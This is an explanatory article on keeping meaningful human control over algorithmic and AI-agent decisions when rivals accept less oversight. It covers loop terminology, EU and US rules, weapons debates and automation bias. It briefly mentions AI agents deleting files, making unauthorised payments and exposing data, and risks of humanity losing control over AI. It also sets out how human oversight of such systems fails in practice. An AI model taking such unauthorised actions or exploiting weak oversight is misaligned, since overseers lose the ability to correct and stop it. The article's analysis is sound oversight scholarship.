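# Human control over delegated algorithmic decisions when rivals accept less oversight

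## The problem: handing decisions to machines while rivals do the same

Human control over algorithmic decisions is the power of people to direct, approve, correct or stop what a computer system decides in their place. Public agencies, armed forces and companies usually promise this control when they automate important decisions, and many laws now require it. Maintaining it takes time and staff, and an organisation that does so may face a competitor or enemy that no longer does. Writers on war, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that human control cannot last long in that situation.

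### What delegation means

People delegate a decision to an algorithm when it makes, or largely determines, a choice they used to make themselves. An official who always follows a risk score when signing decisions has delegated about as much as one who lets the software send out decision letters without review.

A welfare office that has too many claims for its caseworkers can use software to score each claim and draft the refusals. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats people who work alongside algorithms, lists the distribution of benefits among the tasks for which governments already use AI. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to deny anyone a government benefit on an AI output alone, so an official must be involved before a claim is refused. But since September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO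 Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

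The clearest military example is defence against incoming missiles, which requires a response within seconds. Operators switch the system on and set its limits. It can then select and fire at incoming objects while the operators watch. Crootof and colleagues cite a count by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that by 2016 more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences with this kind of supervised mode.

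More recently, offices have begun delegating decisions to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's files. An agent asked to settle the month's invoices chooses which documents to open, which figures to trust and when to pay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how such agents stop to ask the user's permission as they work. It also lists what agents may do without anyone noticing in time: delete files, make unauthorised payments and expose private data.

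### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in that cycle, and much the same terms now describe other kinds of automation. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when an invoice agent waits for a click before each payment. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when the agent pays unless someone presses stop. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene between the system's start and its effect, as when the agent runs overnight with nobody at the screen.

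The categories of human in, on and out of the loop can overlap. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, which covers weapons with or without a supervisor. A further term has come into use for business software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over" the loop, who sets the objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That person is out of the loop for any single decision and learns of individual harms late.

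Restraint means keeping human control, or forgoing a use or a release, even when doing otherwise would benefit oneself. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature because its software is bad shows no restraint, since dropping the signature would leave it worse off. It would show restraint if it kept the requirement even though it would be better off without it. Restraint is unilateral when it does not depend on what rivals do.

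### Where the demand for human control came from

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives the person affected a right to human intervention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses this right alongside the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and treats human oversight as the safeguard on which every such regime relies.

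The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, and read it as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop for lethal force. The directive's wording is looser. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify any particular loop arrangement. The Department of Defense kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so that the policy would keep pace with what AI systems can do.

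Campaigners wanted a firmer limit on delegation. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its launch in April 2013, said, "Humans should never delegate to machines the power to make life-and-death decisions." Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states agreed in November 2013 to hold the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva followed.

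The campaign asked for a ban that would bind every state. The directive governs one country's forces, and data protection law covers only those within its jurisdiction. Those who obey these narrower rules still have rivals who are not bound by them.

### The argument that competition wears control away

*My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016), written by two US Army colonels (one retired) and a professor at the Army War College, argues against American limits on autonomous weapons because rivals may accept less human control. It describes two combatants who each choose between human control and full autonomy. Neither likes full autonomy, because people might lose control of the weapons. But a side that keeps human control while its enemy gives it up decides more slowly and depends on a communications link that the enemy can attack. Either weakness could lose it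 the war, so both sides automate despite the risk of losing control.

Without the battlefield, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Human control costs its holder something that rivals save by dropping it.
2. The saving gives those rivals an advantage.
3. The actor left behind must copy them or lose its influence.
4. No actor can make its rivals keep control.

Human control therefore disappears, or exists only in a rule or on an organisation chart without changing outcomes, even if everyone would prefer to keep it.

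In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind companies that hand substantial control to AI systems, possibly so far behind that they can no longer compete. They write that people who resist this pressure will eventually be replaced by people who do not.

Human control can become rarer in two ways, which call for different remedies. An organisation may give up control because it fears falling behind. Or it may keep its policy and shrink as less careful rivals take its customers or territory, so that control becomes rarer even though nobody has changed their mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows for both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) leans towards the second, describing a race, driven by fear, in which only actors willing to compromise safety stay in. Persuading leaders that control is valuable might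 help against fear, but it does not help a firm that already agrees and is losing its market.

Leaders who fear defeat by a rival may accept a serious risk of losing control over their own weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates this with invented numbers. Military leaders might put the chance of losing control over very powerful autonomous weapons at 10 per cent, and the chance of losing a war without them at 99 per cent. If they regard defeat as the end of everything they defend, they may accept the 10 per cent risk, even if it means risking human extinction. In a story in the same work, commanders wish every country would automate less, but they phase out the human in the loop because they do not trust their adversaries to refrain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the concern to a race between states for AI more capable than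 people, which could end with humanity losing control over AI altogether.

In September 2026, heads of leading AI companies agreed that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from these statements and observes that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. According to the paper, organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", without any machine having to seize it. The executives who say they cannot stop alone have an interest in being believed, so their word does not settle whether they could.

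### What would make the premises false

Human control may not be a net disadvantage. A reviewer who catches an expensive error saves enough money to cover many hours of review, and an actor that drops control takes on the errors along with the savings. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker, correctly judged a computer's report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* presents the story as a warning about automated retaliation, but it is also evidence against the first premise, because his judgement protected his own side as much as the enemy. Some forms of control also add little burden. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. Nobody has to approve each trade, and the halt applies equally to every trader on the exchange.

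It also matters which level of control an actor gives up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and notes that someone can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A captain who stops approving each shot of the ship's missile defence may have more control over whether the ship survives. If so, approving each shot was mostly a burden, and the captain loses little by giving it up.

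Even a real time saving may bring no competitive advantage. Seconds can decide whether a ship survives an attack, but they hardly matter to a benefit claim that takes weeks, and the welfare office has no rival that could take its claimants away. The argument about competition therefore does not apply directly to the welfare office, yet Homeland Security still loosened its own rule. Budgets, convenience and politics can weaken control even without a competitor, so a decline in control is not by itself evidence of competition.

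It is less clear whether competition has weakened oversight at the Pentagon. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. This is a small sample out of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. Competition may be a cause, since the department wants an "AI-first" force, but so may neglect, since it had filled only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches the guidelines.

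An actor whose rival accepts less oversight may have options besides copying the rival or losing influence. It may keep customers or allies who value its caution, or make up the lost speed by other means. Brecher and colleagues proposed a middle course in which the United States would build autonomous weapons, partly because they thought a known ability to use them was most likely to persuade adversaries to hold back. They also expected an arms race, which may leave little room for this middle course.

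Their 2016 article also shows, probably unintentionally, that believing a rival has an advantage can lead a government to give up human control even when the advantage is imaginary. It predicted battalions of autonomous Russian robots by 2018. None took the field that year, and in 2025 most military drones still needed human control. But a government that believed the forecast would have had the same reason to drop its own control as one facing real battalions. An actor can therefore disprove the second premise in practice and still find that its competitors act on it.

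A legislature can bind all the companies in its country at once, so the claim that no actor can bind its rivals is too strong for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legislatures can be relied on to do this, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy. States have no common legislature, but they can sign treaties. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. Brecher and colleagues offer a counterexample in the naval treaties of the 1930s, which tried to constrain submarine warfare but which the United States and Germany ignored once war came. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) still presents cooperation, on a scale it calls unprecedented, as a hopeful way to remove the competitive pressure itself.

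Brecher and colleagues call the rivals' situation a prisoner's dilemma and argue that better information about the other side would make cooperation more likely. In a strict prisoner's dilemma it would not, because each side gains by dropping control even when it knows that the other will keep it. Their description better fits a situation in which each side would prefer to keep control if it were sure the other would too. Inspection might then be enough to secure cooperation, whereas an agreement in a strict prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

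Some rivals may not want to keep control. In a speech quoted in the same article, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, offered what he called a hypothesis that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so drift towards full automation. He based it on Soviet plans for an automated strike system, which is thin support for a claim about every such state. If he was right, though, some rivals would choose full automation even without pressure from competitors, and a promise of mutual restraint offers them little.

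### Why it matters whether control works

Competition can erode human oversight only where that oversight works. If the person who approves payments clicks "yes" to everything, a rival that removes the person saves a salary and loses no safety. Policymakers can create such ineffective oversight through what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They see that an algorithm has weaknesses and add a human who is supposed to lack them, but forget that a person and a machine working together fail in ways of their own.

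AI agents make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues report "approval fatigue", in which users faced with repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of such systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. Using several agents compounds the volume of activity, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure.

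Removing a human reviewer might break the law or alarm customers, so a company under pressure from rivals can instead keep the reviewer and double the number of agents that send requests. The organisation chart stays the same and every payment still has a named approver, but each decision gets half the attention, which halves the cost of review per decision.

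## What makes human control meaningful

An approver who receives twice as many payment requests can still refuse any of them, but she no longer has time to find out which ones to refuse. Writers on weapons, and later on medicine, cars and public administration, have called what she has lost "meaningful human control". Control is meaningful when a person has the knowledge, time, authority and means to use it, so that the outcome can depend on it. Control that exists only on paper is nominal. Writers agree on little beyond this rough contrast. Their disagreements matter to anyone with a rival, because control is much slower and more expensive under some definitions than others.

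### The first definitions

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when his non-governmental organisation, Article 36, pressed the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted campaigners to build their case for a prohibition around "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 started from two premises. The first was that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force without human control. The second was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of the situation, does not exercise substantive control, so putting a human in the loop is not enough.

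Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, finds only a passing conception of what control requires in the early documents. Roff and Moyes expanded it in 2016, but Wood thinks they did not fully explore its foundations or its relation to the other rules of war. They did settle on the individual attack as the unit of control, and much of the later dispute concerns that choice.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) identified three roles for the human: preventing a malfunctioning weapon from causing harm, being someone to hold responsible if the weapon breaches international law, and taking the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property instead of leaving them to a machine. One person may fill only some of these roles. A court could blame an officer who signs for a strike she had no chance to examine, but she would not have caught a malfunction, and she hardly took the decision.

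The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests the group probably changed its wording because some states thought the older phrase too political. In its 2025 draft text, the group still expects the people responsible for a weapon to be able to predict, trace and explain its effects.

### Tracking and tracing

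Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the idea of meaningful human control a philosophical basis in 2018. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They turned these two requirements into conditions on the use of machines.

The first condition is tracking, which means that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) divides this into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other, and acting on the result. A passenger in a self-driving car may want to get home for a football match, but presumably doesn't want the car to take corners at high speed to do so. The car must also obey a stop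 sign that the passenger would ignore, because other people's reasons count too.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's behaviour must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one relevant person, who knows what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. That person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility, so an organisation cannot meet the condition just by naming somebody.

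A system could in principle meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and having a person approve every decision would not ensure that it met either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

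Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for a machine. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, but Wood holds that he still controls it and has merely forgotten about his colleague. He adds that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and uses it criminally. This second example is less convincing, because the shooter controls the gun but has no idea where the bullets will land, which is the danger to people nearby. It also fits poorly with Wood's later condition that users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results.

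### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski accepts the framework but finds a gap in it. Tracking assumes that weighing the relevant reasons shows what the system should do, but often it does not. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers ought to settle the matter, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it is common.

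Three proposals for tracking do not solve the problem. Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes that systems respond only to good reasons and ignore the user's other motives. A car built this way might refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, which many people would find intrusive, and good reasons often fail to settle a choice. Another proposal limits in advance which reasons a system may consider, so that a car never evaluates its passenger's destination, but the remaining reasons can still leave the choice open.

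The third proposal, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, ranks reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. An immediate wish gives way when it conflicts with a more distant reason such as safety. A car would let its owner take the wheel, then take it back if she failed to slow down for an obstacle. This ranking could produce an answer every time, but only by placing all the reasons on a common scale, and Kozlovski doubts that such a scale always exists. For example, an officer whose unpaid soldiers have mutinied must weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each a number and compute the ideal punishment, but the result would be falsely precise.

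Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B and cites A's age. A's age shows why A is a reasonable choice, but not why A should come before B, who has other factors in his favour. A doctor who must answer for the decision needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in. Because the recommendation is reasonable, she may also find nothing to object to and get used to accepting whatever the system proposes. Some theorists would have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but the system would then be much less useful if such cases are common.

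Kozlovski concedes that, for assigning blame, it may be enough to know that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. People can therefore still use the tracking condition to rule out bad decisions. But when several options are reasonable, people can, on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account, commit themselves to one and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. The human's role in such decisions is not to catch errors, so a company that removed the human would see no rise in its error rate and could easily conclude that it had lost nothing.

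### Presence, responsibility and explanation

Human presence does not guarantee control, and Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish the two in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They treat the software as a machine that can pause to consult a person, and the person's answers as a function. A question to the person is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, not counting the power to stop the machine.

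If the machine asks no real questions, the person is only monitoring, meaning that changing *f* can stop *T* but cannot otherwise alter its result. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. If the machine asks exactly one real question and returns the answer as its result, the person makes the final choice, as when the planner offers several routes. If it asks more than one, the person is involved throughout, as when the planner discusses destination, stops and timing with the driver.

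Chiodo and colleagues prefer the last arrangement because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets a person exercise judgement. It is also more practical, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish as many outcomes as a list of 2²⁰ options, and nobody can read a list of more than a million routes. Their ranking works less well where stopping the machine is the most important thing a person can do. Someone who can only refuse a strike falls in the lowest category, even though refusing may save lives. Chiodo and colleagues do recognise that the power to stop is crucial for safety.

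A person can also be responsible without having much control. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her, and it warned the human driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg earlier. But Uber had asked the driver to stay ready to intervene through long stretches with nothing to do, and both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver alone. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

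Someone with formal authority may lack the knowledge to use it. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary executive who has the final say on hiring. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited system that is biased against Black women, though he has good reason to think the system is unbiased. Philosophers distinguish between responsibility as being open to blame, as being able to justify a decision, and as making a decision that reflects one's own values. On Kozlovski's account, Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of these senses, even though he had the power to hire April.

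Santoni de Sio argued in 2024 that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing such gaps in responsibility, though an explanation of the system's reasoning might have helped Herbert. A clerk may know why a program refused a claim but have no power to change the decision. A soldier can use a well-tested missile responsibly without being able to follow its calculations.

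Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explanation and responsibility. Frequent exchanges between human and machine make the process easier to follow, but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused the outcome. If a person only gives a single approval at the end, it is easy to name who is responsible, but that person may know very little about how the machine reached its result. If this trade-off holds, laws that hold one clearly identifiable person liable could encourage companies to choose the arrangement in which that person understands least.

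### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Official EU guidelines state that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), a notice from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their human review as meaningful whether or not it is.

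Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, advises that reviewers should be able to consider facts the algorithm cannot interpret. A program may treat a blank address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. Reviewers also need enough time, although the draft sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. They must be allowed to overrule the algorithm, do so when necessary, and not fear punishment for a mistake. Organisations can test reviewers by planting errors for them to find. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version still calls for manageable workloads and real authority to override, and recommends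 monitoring how often reviewers use that authority.

The draft is presented as a tool, not a checklist, but the authority has applied the same idea to a public body. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) wrote to the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) about software that selects taxpayers as risks. One of the legal conditions it listed was that the selection may significantly affect a person only after meaningful human intervention. In its response, the Belastingdienst reported the authority's concern that such intervention did not always take place, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. An office therefore needs evidence that its reviewers affect decisions.

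Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and employment, so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

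US Directive 3000.09 backs its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with some design requirements, which Wood quotes. An autonomous weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on its status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements do not call for a human decision on each attack, so a commander's advance choices might be enough. They may also change soon, because the president ordered an update in June 2026.

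An arrangement can satisfy some of the rules on data protection, AI systems and weapons but not others. A recruitment company could buy software with an excellent override function, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act intends, and then give its reviewers ten seconds per applicant. The decisions might still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Chiodo and colleagues criticise both European laws for concentrating on what the human does at the end of the process and for not specifying which arrangements are good enough.

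### Does a strict definition amount to a ban?

Requiring a person to control each attack would rule out every weapon that selects its own targets beyond human reach. Wood calls this standard a "ban in disguise". It would also rule out automated defences against cyberattacks, along with many missile defences and vehicle protection systems that armed forces have used for decades with little objection. It might even exclude shells that scatter smaller explosives, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions when they disperse.

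Some of the campaigners have always been open about wanting to ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and that only a ban could guarantee this. Supporters of this definition see its exclusion of autonomous weapons as a reason to adopt it. Roff, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control had never meant direct physical control over weapons, and that it concerned "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans".

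Wood defends a similar alternative. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop. They can limit a weapon's range and explosive load, choose where and when it operates, and set the level of sensor confidence required before it fires. Soldiers already use mines, long-range artillery and missiles that they cannot recall after launch.

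The comparison works for weapons whose behaviour users can predict, and Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for defining control, but competition makes it less safe to rely on in practice, because an army that fears defeat may sincerely believe it must let its weapons operate over a larger area and for longer. The strict definition has a different weakness, which is that an army that needs missile defence cannot comply with it and may end up ignoring the standard altogether.

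The choice of definition also affects the argument about competition. If control means that people approve every attack, it always takes time and requires a communications link, as the argument's first premise assumes. If limits set in advance count as control, an army may be able to keep control while losing little speed.

### Four cases

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve a strike proposed by a targeting program. She is in the loop, but she is much like the person in Article 36's second premise, who presses a button because a computer indicates it. Wood accepts some weapons that nobody supervises, but he also criticises this arrangement. He argues that people who defer to such programs hand over their will to the machine, even though they formally make every decision. Both the strict and the permissive view would therefore probably deny that her control is meaningful. That conclusion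 could change if she had already watched the site for an hour and used the ten seconds to check that no civilians had arrived, because she would have had time to form her own judgement before the program proposed the strike.

A commander might send an anti-tank weapon into a valley for one hour with no way to recall it. In an example from Wood, such a weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Human Rights Watch's standard would still rule it out, because nobody controls the individual attacks. On the more permissive view, the commander may have meaningful control, but only while his knowledge of the valley remains accurate. If refugees on tractors arrive after forty minutes, he cannot call the weapon back. An hour may be acceptable in an empty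 desert but far too long beside a main road. An army under pressure from an enemy could extend the hour to six and still truthfully report that a commander sets the limits.

A caseworker in a benefits office is allowed to override a risk score, but a proper check takes time and her manager penalises delay, so she has a personal reason to accept the score. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose conditions Chiodo and colleagues adopt, hold that effective overseers need to understand the system, be able to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and share the aims of oversight. The caseworker may meet the first two conditions, but the penalty discourages her from acting on her judgement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a similar case in Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for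 errors and rarely went against the algorithm.

If the caseworker overrides only the most obvious mistakes, the score effectively determines the other cases, and a regulator could reasonably treat those as solely automated. A low override rate alone would not prove this, since the scores might be good. Testing whether she catches planted errors would give better evidence. The manager could remove the problem by no longer penalizing her for time spent on checks, though an office under pressure to cut costs has a reason to keep doing so.

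Finally, a supervisor watches a hundred AI agents and has a stop button that nobody has ever tried, so nobody knows whether it works. She has stop authority, meaning that the organisation recognises her power to halt the system, and the button resembles the one in Article 14. But payments that the agents have already started might go through after the agents stop. She may also hesitate to press the button, because stopping one faulty agent would stop the other ninety-nine too. The company could give each agent its own stop button and a spending limit, which would work like the commander's limits on area and time. A working button will not help if she does not notice the fault, so the company could also make one agent misbehave on purpose, then measure how long she takes to notice and how long the agent takes to stop.

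## Whether people can use the control they are given

A person supervising a hundred AI agents has to notice a fault, understand it and decide that it is worth stopping the agents for before she uses her stop button. Psychologists have studied people in similar positions since autopilots and automated control rooms became common, and have found several ways that people with full formal control over a machine can fail to use it.

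### How an overseer fails

People struggle to stay attentive when they watch a reliable machine. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even keen observers stop watching a display properly after about half an hour if it hardly ever changes. Making the machine more reliable adds to the problem because there are fewer errors to notice. If a clerk checks 200 payments a day and the program that processes them gets one in a thousand wrong, she sees about one error in a working week. If the program improves to one error in ten thousand, she sees about one every ten weeks, after checking thousands of payments without finding a mistake.

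People grow complacent, or too ready to defer, when a machine is usually right, which some philosophers call the "control problem". The danger is greatest when a machine works well enough for people to trust it but still makes serious mistakes. Operators stay alert if a machine fails often, and their inattention does little harm if it almost never fails. Experts are about as prone to complacency as novices.

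The philosophers who describe the problem conclude that, except in special cases, nobody should use a decision tool where the stakes are high unless it is significantly better than a competent person at the task. An organisation whose tool falls short can automate only the parts of the decision that a machine does almost perfectly, and leave people with real work on the rest. With great care, it may also use a plainly weak tool as an extra source of information, because nobody will trust such a tool enough to stop thinking. This rule assumes that someone can measure whether the tool or the person is better. That is feasible for spotting fraudulent invoices, but much harder for the choices Kozlovski describes, where several answers are reasonable and there is no error rate to compare.

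People who only monitor a system also lose skill, because they get no practice. They are then expected to take over when something goes wrong, which usually requires more skill than the routine work did. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The pilots had relied on automated systems they did not fully understand, and could not fly the plane properly by hand when those systems failed. Even specialists who notice something odd may not recognise what it means. OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until July.

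Overseers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alert appeared, or to follow advice that other evidence contradicts. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not reliably prevent this. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations made the choices less accurate.

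Finally, disagreeing with the machine is often harder on the overseer than agreeing with it. An overseer who accepts a bad recommendation shares the blame with the software and whoever bought it, but one who overrides a good recommendation takes the blame alone. Some agencies also require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, while accepting a recommendation takes one click. The EDPS adds that in the Polish employment offices where staff feared punishment for errors, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

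### Adding a human to make up for the machine

Crootof and colleagues describe the "MABA-MABA trap" of adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses. People handle unusual cases better than algorithms do, but they may lose some of that strength when their role changes. A caseworker who used to investigate claims now monitors a program that investigates them, and people are bad at sustained monitoring. The combined system may be as slow as the human and as rigid as the machine.

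Switching a system to manual can reduce people's control over it. Crootof and colleagues recount the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering between stations by accident. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

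A human reviewer can still be much better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, against 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference. Even so, if the agency had removed the reviewers to save money, it would probably have accused more innocent people. But the reviewed accusations were still wrong so often that advertising "human review" would have been little assurance of accuracy.

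Rules on human oversight rarely require figures like these. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His sample was not random. Ten of the documents concern American risk-assessment tools that he chose because they were controversial, and all ten are among the fourteen that require discretion. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide, but his criticism of the approaches does not depend on them.

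Green's first finding is that the evidence does not support these policies, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Oversight can fail because people trust an algorithm too much or too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, typically by detaining people whom the tool would release. Several studies also found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

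His second finding is that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame to frontline staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it. When Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

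Having a human involved also reassures the public. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes and then surveyed 223 people about a city that uses software to detect illegal rentals. Participants thought better of a human working with an AI system than of the system alone. They judged a description and could not know whether the human would catch anything. An organisation can therefore gain much of this goodwill even if its reviewer never changes an outcome.

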